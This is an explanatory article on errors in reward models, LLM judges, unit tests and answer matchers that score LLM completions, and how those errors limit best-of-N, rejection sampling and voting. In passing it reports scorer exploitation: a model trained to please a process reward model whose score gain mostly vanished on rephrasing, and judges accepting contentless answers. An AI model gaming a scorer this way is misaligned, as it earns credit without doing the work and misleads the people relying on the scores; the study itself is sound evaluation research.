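# Noise in the Reward Models and Verifiers That Rank LLM Completions, and Its Effect on Choosing a Sampling Strategy

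## How are completions ranked, and what does it mean to choose a sampling strategy?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. If the prompt is a question, the continuation is an answer, and running the model again usually gives a different answer. Many systems therefore draw several full answers, or completions, from one model (the generator), grade them with an automatic scorer, and submit the one with the highest score. Researchers call this repeated sampling and consider it a form of test-time scaling, because it uses extra computing power when the model answers rather than during training. It can raise accuracy a great deal, but the scorer makes mistakes, which affect both the choice of which completion to submit and the choice of how to sample.

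### Why one prompt gives many completions

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Two completions that start the same way can diverge at a single token and end in different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much completions vary. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text-generation methods, defines it as a number that divides the model's raw token scores before they are converted to probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, higher values flatten it, and as the temperature approaches 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

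Temperature 0 should make the output repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to server load. A server handles requests in batches whose size varies with load, and batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded.

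Variety helps because a model that usually fails on a question may occasionally succeed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With enough completions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 98% of the problems had at least one correct completion. Submitting the most frequent answer got only about 43% of the problems right, so the hard part was picking out the correct answers.

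### The scorers

The strictest scorer is a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, but most domains have no such checker. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call a proof checker an oracle verifier because it never accepts a wrong proof. It can fail to accept a correct one, for instance by running out of time, but the system can then draw another.

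Unit tests are the usual scorer for code. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, so a program with a bug that no test triggers will pass. For questions with a short final answer, an answer matcher extracts the answer from the completion and compares it with a reference. Crude matchers can fail to recognize equivalent answers that are worded differently. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes". Better matchers, such as the Math-Verify toolkit, check whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent. Both kinds need a reference answer, which a deployed system doesn't have for a new question, so people mostly use matchers to grade benchmarks and label training data.

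An LLM judge is a language model prompted with the question, a completion and a request for a verdict. It needs no reference answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), the judges reason step by step and then answer "correct" or "incorrect". The judge's output is also sampled, so a second call on the same completion can return the opposite verdict.

Reward models give a number instead of a verdict. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the common construction: take an LLM and replace the part that outputs token probabilities with a part that outputs one number. An outcome reward model gives one such score to the whole completion. Developers can train it on completions with right-or-wrong labels, or on pairs in which one completion is better than the other. For pairs the standard loss is

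−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the better and the worse completion and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the loss down, and with it the better completion's score up relative to the worse one's. Only the difference between the scores appears in the formula. Add 10 to both and the loss stays the same, so this training by itself gives a score of, say, 2.1 no absolute meaning.

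A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this fills a gap left by models that judge only final answers. To rank whole completions, a system must reduce the step scores to one number, usually the last score, the lowest score or the product of them all. The meaning of a step score depends on the training labels. Some developers have people mark each step as right or wrong, while others have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Liu and colleagues note that these labels can disagree, since a logically sound step may not help reach the right answer.

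### Ranking and verification

A system can use a scorer to rank completions or to verify them. Ranking compares the completions with one another and takes the best. Verification accepts or rejects each completion on its own, against a fixed criterion. Stroebl and colleagues make this distinction but acknowledge that it blurs in practice, partly because many papers call reward models "verifiers". The distinction is still useful because different errors harm ranking and verification.

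*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing the top-scored completion depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change the choice. Ranking always returns a completion, even when all of them are wrong. Verification can reject them all, but it needs a well-placed threshold. If a reward model's scores all rise by the same amount, it ranks completions exactly as before but, with a fixed threshold, becomes a more lenient verifier.

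A reward model can serve as a verifier if a cut-off is applied to its scores, and an LLM judge can rank completions if several of its verdicts are averaged. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for International Mathematical Olympiad problems that, in one configuration, accepts a proof only if all eight judgments from an LLM verifier pass it, and ranks proofs by the average of those same judgments. Wrongly rejecting a good proof then does limited harm, because the proof keeps its high average, usually stays in line for further refinement, and remains available as a fallback if the system accepts nothing else.

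### The strategies

A sampling strategy fixes which generator to sample, how many completions to draw, how to check them and which one to submit. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, treat a strategy as a method together with its settings, so taking the best of 8 and taking the best of 64 count as two strategies. Suppose six completions of one question arrive in this order:

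| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 12 | 15 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The baseline is one sample: draw a single completion and submit it. Here that gives 12, with no scorer involved.

Best-of-N draws N completions and submits the one with the highest score, so best-of-6 gives 20. Researchers were already using the idea to parse sentences in 2005, before LLMs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) credits its standard form to Cobbe and colleagues, who sampled many solutions to a math problem and ranked them with a trained verifier.

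Rejection sampling draws completions until one scores above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.55, it stops at the second draw and submits 15, so it never generates the completion that would have scored 0.9. A real system also needs a limit on attempts and a rule for what to do when it reaches that limit. Lu and colleagues allowed ten attempts and kept the last completion if the judge had accepted none.

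Majority voting, or self-consistency, ignores the scores and submits the most frequent final answer, which is 12, with three votes. It relies on the correct answer appearing more often than any particular wrong answer, and it needs answers that software can compare, so it suits arithmetic far better than essays. Score-weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and submits the one with the highest total, which is 15, with 1.1, compared with 0.9 for 20 and 0.6 for 12.

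Beam search brings the scorer in before the completions are finished. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, the system keeps N partial solutions, extends each by up to W possible next steps, scores the results with a process reward model and keeps the best N. It repeats this for at most D rounds and then takes a majority vote. A scoring error here can kill a good solution halfway through. (An older form of beam search works token by token and uses the model's own probabilities as the score.)

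So one set of six completions yields three different submissions, depending only on the selection rule. The choice of rule can also change accuracy substantially on real benchmarks. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) sampled solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, and applied several rules to sets of 32. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, a single sample was right 51.9% of the time, best-of-32 60.8%, majority voting 66.6% and score-weighted voting 68.8%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, best-of-32 slightly outperformed majority voting, 63.9% to 63.5%. Weighted voting again beat both, but no one could have known the order of the other two without measuring it.

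### Error rates in a running example

Take a generator whose single-sample accuracy, written p, is 0.3: any one completion is correct with probability 0.3. A verifier checks its work. The verifier's true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct completions that it accepts, is 0.9. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong completions that it accepts, is 0.2. Out of 100 completions, on average:

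| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The verifier gives the right verdict on 83 of the 100, which sounds respectable. But a user sees only accepted completions, and 14 of those 41 are wrong. The share of accepted completions that are correct is the precision, here 27/41, or about 0.66. In symbols,

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)).

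Precision depends on the generator as well as the verifier. With a weaker generator, p = 0.1, the same verifier accepts 9 correct completions for every 18 wrong ones, so precision drops to a third. Lu and colleagues therefore evaluate a verifier by its "verifier gain", which is precision minus single-sample accuracy. In the running example the gain is 0.36. This is also how much accuracy rejection sampling adds over a single sample if the system can keep drawing until the verifier accepts a completion.

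Coverage, or pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N completions is correct. If every draw succeeds independently with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which for p = 0.3 gives 0.83 at five draws and 0.97 at ten. Coverage rises more slowly when questions differ in difficulty, as real ones do. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, its coverage would be 96% after ten draws. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured solve rates. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

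No strategy that submits one of its N completions can have accuracy higher than coverage, and most have much lower accuracy. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage minus the strategy's accuracy. For majority voting on MATH, this gap was about 55 percentage points.

### True value, proxy value and the problem of choosing

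The true value of a strategy is the expected real quality of what it submits. For best-of-N, Gui and colleagues write it as V_N = E[R], where R is the true quality of the top-scored completion. When R is 1 for a correct completion and 0 for a wrong one, V_N is simply accuracy. Extra completions cost money and time, so Huang and colleagues subtract both to get a utility:

utility = accuracy − λ_T × (tokens generated) − λ_L × (waiting time),

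where the two weights λ_T and λ_L say how much the user minds each cost. In the running example, rejection sampling needs 1/0.41, or about 2.4, completions on average. Let a correct answer be worth 1 and checking cost nothing. Rejection sampling then beats one sample as long as each completion costs less than about 0.25, and loses beyond that.

That calculation used the true accuracies, 0.30 and 0.66, which can't be observed while the system is running because measuring them requires the correct answers. Labelled questions can supply an estimate, but labels are expensive and the scorer is already available. A strategy's value can instead be estimated from the scorer's own output, for instance as the average score of the submitted completions or the share that pass the verifier. This estimate is called the proxy value, and it can be badly misleading. Under best-of-N, an extra completion either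 beats the current top score or leaves it unchanged, so the proxy value never falls as N grows. Gui and colleagues stress that correctness can fall over the same range.

The shortcut can also go unnoticed in an ordinary benchmark. Stroebl and colleagues selected programs using the unit tests of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and then graded the selected programs with a much larger set of tests. The larger set exposed many wrong programs that had passed the original tests, more of them from weaker models. They observe that these errors would have gone undetected if they had used the original tests for both selection and grading.

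In the running example, the verifier accepts 41% of single samples, but 30% of single samples are correct, so the acceptance rate overstates accuracy by 11 points. Every completion that rejection sampling submits has passed the verifier, so its proxy value is 100% against a true 66%, an error of 34 points. These errors don't cancel when the strategies are compared, because the error is larger for the strategy that relies more on the verifier. Rejection sampling appears to gain 59 points over a single sample when it really gains 36. By the proxy, it is worthwhile until each completion costs about 0.41, but the true limit is about 0.25. Between those two costs, a developer who trusts the verifier's figures will choose rejection sampling and end up worse off than with one sample.

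## How large are scoring errors, and what pattern do they follow?

The verifier in the running example accepts 20% of wrong completions and rejects 10% of correct ones. Real scorers vary widely. Some answer matchers accept almost no wrong answers, while LLM judges can accept half of them. Published error rates are hard to compare because they have different denominators. In the running example the FPR is 20%, but 34% of the accepted completions (14 of 41) are wrong. An auditor could report either number as the rate of false positives.

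### Unit tests

Researchers measure how often wrong programs get past a test suite by adding tests and counting the programs that used to pass and now fail. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers* and report that an 80-fold expansion of HumanEval's tests cut measured coverage by as much as 29%. On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended tests make mistakes too.

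SWE-bench Verified, a harder case, has 500 tasks, each built from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. An AI agent writes a code change, or patch, and hidden tests decide whether it passes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. They had a language model write tests for code that the original tests never ran. The model then wrote plausible but faulty patches, along with tests to catch the ones that still passed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. One task involved giving a database password to a program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that would fail on a numeric one.

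That 19.8% is a share of accepted patches, so it isn't an FPR. Thirty agents each attempting 500 tasks made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all 3,959 of those patches were wrong, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, an FPR of about 36%.

The estimate also depends on how thoroughly auditors look for errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect. *SWE-Proof* (2026) puts the figure at 26.8%, using an auditor that searches for any test that the agent's patch fails and the developers' fix passes. Such a test may sometimes penalize a harmless difference. Yu and colleagues had the same problem on 53 of the 500 tasks, where they had to revise or remove new tests that required details of the developers' fix. They call this a false-negative rate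 of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with bad tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

The original tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix with a different function name fails. OpenAI picked these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the audit didn't cover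 the other 362.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) covered all 500 tasks. Two LLM judges read each task's description and tests, and flagged the 23% of tasks where both thought the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. The researchers then had a language model loosen the requirements the judges objected to and reran 2,186 failed patches, 61% of which passed. That 61% is an upper bound on the share that had been wrongly rejected, because looser tests also let wrong patches through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

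SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement in February 2026, has similar problems. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, some because their tests were too strict and others because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

### Answer matchers

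Rule-based answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these matchers accept are correct, but the matchers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, the matchers accept 35% to 58% of correct answers.

*TinyV* (2025) examines these false rejections in mathematical reasoning. Its main figure, as given by Gupta and Joshi, is that 38.5% of about 226,000 responses rejected by a matcher were correct. Most of these differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation. Another study in the survey found that a matcher rejected only 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of rejected responses and the second is a share of correct answers. Suppose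 a generator gets 850 of 1,000 questions right, and a matcher rejects 10.4% of the correct answers and all 150 wrong ones. It rejects 88 correct answers, which make up 37% of its 238 rejections.

How often a matcher rejects correct answers depends heavily on its settings. The survey describes an audit that tested four configurations of widely used matchers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The most lenient accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%. The audit also found that one matcher wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, presumably because of a tolerance for rounding.

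Proof checkers avoid such problems, but they certify only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which can still be a bad translation of the original question. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that automatically translated answers into formal statements before proving them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

### LLM judges and reward models

LLM judges tend to make the opposite error, accepting too many completions. The table compares three scorers on MATH-500. The first two rows come from Gupta and Joshi. The third comes from Iyengar, who used eight LLM judges' verdicts on completions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to calculate how a judge picked at random would perform.

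| Scorer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 0% | 10.4% |
| An LLM verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| One of eight LLM judges, at random | 50.7% | 6.9% |

The matcher has a big advantage here, because it can look at the reference answer.

Two separate benchmarks for this kind of scorer are called VerifyBench. On hard items in one, general-purpose LLMs lost about 20 points of accuracy and the best systems lost 8. In the other, models trained specifically to verify were more accurate than general LLMs but missed valid variants of an answer. Accuracy varies more outside mathematics. Some judges grade responses against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. Eighteen judges had balanced accuracies from 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on items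 that were met and the accuracy on items that weren't, so guessing would get 50%.

A reward model's false positive rate (FPR) depends on the cut-off score for accepting a response. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A lower cut-off would accept more correct and more wrong responses. The wrong responses in that test were made by corrupting data, and a generator's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

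### Why averaging removes only some of the error

An error rate leaves out whether the scorer would make the same mistake again, and whether its mistakes have anything in common. One can write the score of a completion as a sum:

score = quality + b + f + u + ε.

Here b is an error shared by every completion of the question, f is an error tied to features such as length or style, u is an error specific to this completion, and ε is random error. If the system scores the same completion again, only ε changes. Averaging k independent scores of that completion divides the standard deviation of ε by √k and leaves b, f and u unchanged.

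Suppose ε has a standard deviation of 0.2 and u has one of 0.1. A single score is then typically off by about 0.22, the average of four scores by 0.14, and the average of 16 by 0.11. More repeats cannot bring the typical error below 0.1. The same applies to pass/fail verdicts. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer three times out of four, the average of many verdicts approaches 0.75, although the correct score is 0.

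Aggarwal and Hu's judges made some random errors, but most of their misses repeated in an identical rerun. They were grading benchmark tasks, not completions. The researchers tuned their prompt on 138 tasks, 75 of which they already knew to have over-strict tests. The judges missed 14 of the 75 in the first run. In the second, they missed 12 of those 14 again, along with three others. Unit tests and answer matchers normally give the same verdict every time, so nearly all of their error repeats. Using a different judge helps only to the extent that its errors are different, and judges share many errors.

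Errors tied to features of the answers are especially bad for ranking, because picking the highest-scoring completion favors answers with overrated features. If a reward model overrates long answers, best-of-N will tend to submit long answers, unless all the completions are equally long. Gupta and Joshi report a study that gave judges responses with no real content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. Ordinary generators rarely produce empty answers, but wording can affect the scores of ordinary answers too. In another study, researchers trained a model to score well with a process reward model, and 43% of the gain in score disappeared when they rephrased the responses.

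An error that depends on the question can be harmless under one selection rule and serious under another. Equal leniency towards every completion of a question affects verification but not ranking. Iyengar found such leniency on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The judges' true and false positive rates both correlated with question difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65. Since the two rates moved together, the variation was mostly in the judges' leniency rather than their accuracy. Other question-dependent errors do affect ranking. For example, a test that requires an undisclosed function name fails correct patches that use another name, along with wrong ones. On average, the top 30 submissions solved 88% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges left unflagged, but only 31% of the flagged ones. Some of that gap may be because the flagged tasks were harder anyway.

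Mathematical models of verifiers usually ignore these patterns. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume one FPR and one false-negative rate for every question and answer, though they acknowledge that real errors can depend on content. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write code while flipping some of the test results, either separately for each completion or for all completions of a prompt at once. They found that the grouping of errors matters as well as their number, since separate flips generally did more damage at the same 10% flip rate, but the researchers ran most of these comparisons only once or twice.

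Two verifiers with the same pooled TPR and FPR can also lead to different accuracy in selection, depending on how their errors are spread across questions. Suppose the running generator, with p = 0.3 on every question, is paired with a verifier that gets 10% of its verdicts wrong. If the errors hit completions independently, then out of 100 completions the verifier accepts 27 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, and rejection sampling submits a correct answer 79% of the time. If instead every verdict is reversed on one question in ten and every verdict is right on the rest, the pooled counts are still 27 and 7, but rejection sampling submits a correct answer 90% of the time.

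### Pooled accuracy and ranking within one question

Researchers often compare reward models by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, because it doesn't require choosing an acceptance threshold. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as that threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct completion scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect scorer has an AUC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5.

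The catch is in which completions get compared. Suppose a scorer grades four completions of an easy question and four of a hard one:

| | Scores of correct completions | Scores of wrong completions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Hard question | 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |

Pooling the completions from both questions gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a correct and a wrong completion. The correct one scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 0.81. But best-of-N only compares completions for the same question. Each question has three correct-wrong pairs, and the correct completion scores higher in two of them, for an AUC of 0.67. The pooled AUC is higher mainly because correct answers to the easy question outscore wrong answers to the hard one in all nine such pairs.

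In a much worse case, a scorer would give 1 to every completion of the easy question and 0 to every completion of the hard one. Its pooled AUC would be 0.75, but it would be useless for best-of-N because all the completions of each question would be tied.

Iyengar measured the gap between pooled and within-issue AUC for a real scorer, an LLM that estimates the probability that a patch is correct. The same agent made 22 attempts at each of 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The pooled AUC was 0.79. The within-issue AUC was 0.75, which means that, given one correct and one wrong patch for the same issue, the verifier would pick the correct one about 75% of the time. An issue's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it, so the scores partly reflected how easy the issue was. The gap of 0.04 is modest, but it comes from one verifier and one set of issues,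 and it could be larger elsewhere.

Plain accuracy has the same problem. If every completion of a question is wrong, a judge that rejects them all improves its pooled accuracy, but no ranking could have selected a correct answer. Only questions with both correct and wrong completions test a scorer's ability to choose between them, so it makes sense to calculate the AUC for each of those questions and average the results.

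### Estimating the error rates

The basic way to measure a scorer's errors is to sample completions from the generator, label each one correct or wrong by some more reliable means, and count how many of each kind the scorer accepts.

Error rates estimated from small samples are very uncertain. For the running example's counts (27 of 30 correct completions accepted, and 14 of 70 wrong ones), the Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, gives 95% confidence intervals of 74% to 97% for the TPR and 12% to 31% for the FPR. With the other numbers fixed, that range of FPRs gives a precision between about 0.56 and 0.76. Even these ranges are too narrow if many of the completions answer the same question, because their errors are likely to be related. Aggarwal and Hu dealt with a similar problem in their patch results by calculating intervals from resampled whole tasks rather than individual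 patches.

Labels are expensive, so Cai and colleagues use a small LLM to recheck only a random sample of the rejections. Suppose a matcher accepts 300 completions and rejects 700. If the LLM rechecks 70 of the rejections and finds 5 correct, then about 50 of the 700 are correct, and the matcher wrongly rejects about 50 of 350 correct completions, or 14%. This estimate assumes that the LLM is right and that all 300 accepted completions are correct, which is reasonable for a strict answer matcher but not for most LLM judges.

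The labels used to measure scoring errors may themselves be wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a check of 15 patches that language models had labelled as false positives, meaning wrong patches that passed the tests. One author agreed that 10 of them were wrong, and another agreed on 12. If the labels come from an LLM or a larger test suite, the measured error rate is the rate at which two imperfect scorers disagree.

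The measurements also apply only to the generator that produced the completions, because an FPR is an average over that generator's wrong completions. Suppose a test suite catches every program that crashes but misses half of those with a subtle bug. If 90% of a weak generator's wrong programs crash and the rest have subtle bugs, the FPR is 5%. If only 20% of a stronger generator's wrong programs crash, the same tests have an FPR of 40%. Iyengar found a range nearly that wide with HumanEval's original tests, which accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early chatbot, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Anyone who changes the generator therefore needs to label some of the new completions and measure the scorer again.

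## How do false accepts and false rejects limit the accuracy of the selected completion?

When every answer is either right or wrong, a verifier's error rates determine the accuracy of what the system submits. In the simplest case, the system draws N completions, checks them all and submits a random one from those accepted. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

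### The success formula

Let a = TPR × p be the probability that a completion is correct and passes the verifier. Let s = a + FPR × (1 − p) be the probability that it passes, correct or not. In the running example, a is 0.27 and s is 0.41.

All N completions fail the check with probability (1 − s)^N, so the system has something to submit with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. A completion that passes is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives the probability of submitting a correct answer:

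S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves this formula, along with a longer version for systems that mix several generators. Submitting the first accepted completion gives the same accuracy as submitting a random accepted one, so the formula also covers rejection sampling with a limit of N attempts. For the running example:

| Completions drawn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
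| Coverage | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.997 |

With 16 draws, the batch almost certainly contains a correct completion, but the system submits one only about two times in three. The success rate is already within one percentage point of its final value at eight draws. With more draws, coverage (the chance that the batch contains a correct completion) still rises slightly, and the gap between coverage and the success rate widens.

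With a single draw, the verifier lowers the success rate from 0.30 to 0.27, because it rejects 10% of the correct completions and the system has nothing else to submit. Iyengar measured a larger loss on SWE-bench Verified, where an LLM verifier with a cut-off of 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved in one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%. An easy fix is to submit a rejected completion when none pass. In the running example, this brings success at one draw back to 0.30. At four draws it adds less than one percentage point, because the system seldom uses it and only 3 in 59 rejected completions are correct.

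### What each kind of error costs

As N grows, S_N approaches a/s, which is the verifier's precision. Stroebl and colleagues made this argument about resampling in 2024: drawing again doesn't make a false accept any less likely, so no amount of computing power lifts accuracy past the ceiling. The ceiling is easiest to understand as odds:

odds that an accepted completion is correct = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p).

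In the running example, the odds that the generator's completion is correct start at 3 to 7. Acceptance by the verifier multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which gives odds of 27 to 14, or a 0.66 probability that an accepted completion is correct.

If the verifier never accepts a wrong completion, the accuracy ceiling is 1 whatever the TPR, and false rejects only increase the number of draws needed. With this generator, a perfect verifier needs 9 draws to reach 95% success. A verifier with no false accepts needs 10 draws at a TPR of 0.9 and 21 at a TPR of 0.45.

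When there are false accepts, false rejects also lower the ceiling, though usually by less. In the running example, eliminating every false reject would raise the ceiling only from 0.66 to 0.68, while halving the false accepts would raise it to 0.79. A developer who can make many draws should therefore usually reduce false accepts first. With few draws, this priority can change because, as Iyengar shows, false accepts reduce success by at most N × FPR, which is four percentage points for four draws at an FPR of 1%.

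Lu and colleagues tested whether precision predicts how well rejection sampling works in practice. They used 12 models as both generators and verifiers, and compared each pair's verifier gain (precision minus single-sample accuracy) with the measured improvement. The correlation was considerably stronger with a maximum of ten attempts than with three, as expected, since verifier gain describes the improvement with unlimited attempts. Across their wider set of models, gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

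### When questions differ

The formula assumes that completions are independent given the question, as does *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026). This is reasonable when the system runs the generator afresh on the same prompt each time, but it fails for beam search, where completions can share their opening steps, and for systems that show the model its earlier attempts. The formula still applies when questions differ in difficulty or the verifier is more reliable on some than on others, but one has to apply it to each question separately and average the results.

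Using pooled rates instead can be quite misleading. Suppose half the questions are easy, with p = 0.55, and half are hard, with p = 0.05, while the TPR stays at 0.9 and the FPR at 0.2 on every question. Single-sample accuracy is still 0.3, and precision pooled over all completions is still 0.66. But the ceiling is 0.85 on an easy question and 0.19 on a hard one, which averages to only 0.52. Pooled precision overstates the average ceiling because easy questions supply most of the accepted completions, while the system has to submit one answer to every question.

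An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows such a shortfall. The researchers drew 32 completions for each of 512 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and randomly flipped a chosen share of a correct grader's verdicts.

| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample | 0.209 |
| Majority vote | 0.455 |
| Best-of-32, no verdicts flipped | 0.772 |
| Best-of-32, 10% flipped | 0.531 |
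| Best-of-32, 30% flipped | 0.287 |
| Best-of-32, 50% flipped | 0.211 |

With no verdicts flipped, the accuracy of best-of-32 equaled coverage. Flipping 10% of the verdicts lowered accuracy by 24 points, to 0.531, and with 30% flipped, best-of-32 did worse than a majority vote that used no verifier. If all the questions were equally hard, the ceiling at a 10% flip rate would be 0.70. Uneven difficulty probably explains why the measured accuracy was much lower, since none of the 32 completions was correct on 23% of the questions. A verifier that checked only the format of the answer scored 0.213, so it was about as useful as random verdicts.

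Uneven difficulty also makes a completion less likely to be correct if it was accepted after many rejections, because a long run of rejections suggests a hard question. For a single question with a known p, the number of earlier rejections doesn't affect the chance that the accepted completion is correct. In the easy-and-hard example, a completion accepted on the first draw is correct 66% of the time, compared with 21% for one accepted on the eighth. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in real data. Human experts rechecked accepted answers and found a larger share of false positives among questions that had needed more attempts. LLM judges doing the same rechecking underestimated the problem.

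False rejects also do more harm than a pooled rate suggests if they are concentrated on the same questions. If a verifier rejects a random 10% of correct completions, the system can compensate by drawing a few more, but if it rejects every completion on 10% of the questions, accuracy can't exceed 90% however many the system draws. This second pattern is common in *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models write programs to check the work of AI agents. For each model tested, between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from checking programs that rejected every test case, good or bad.

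### Rejection sampling and the ROC curve

So far the verifier has had one fixed TPR and FPR. If a scorer gives numbers or grades, its error rates depend on which threshold the user chooses. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for any one question, the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N depends only on the single-sample accuracy p and the scorer's ROC curve.

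To see how this works, replace the verifier in the running example with a scorer that gives three grades. Out of 1,000 completions, on average:

| Grade | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 35 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 120 | 105 | 0.53 |
| Low | 30 | 560 | 0.05 |

Accepting high and medium grades gives a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, as before. Accepting only high grades gives a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.05. The ROC curve therefore runs from (0, 0) through (0.05, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9) to (1, 1). Straight lines join these points because a system can reach any point on the line between two of them by choosing at random between their thresholds for each completion.

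Write F for the FPR and T(F) for the TPR at that point on the curve. If rejection sampling can continue until something passes, its accuracy is the precision at the chosen threshold, and its average cost C is one divided by the chance of passing:

C = 1 / (T(F)·p + F·(1 − p)).

Substituting C into the formula for precision gives accuracy = C × p × T(F). Accepting high and medium grades takes 2.4 completions on average, and the selected completion is correct 66% of the time. Accepting only high grades takes 5.4 completions and raises accuracy to 81%. The stricter threshold rejects half of the correct completions, but accuracy rises because it rejects a larger share of the wrong completions that the looser threshold accepted.

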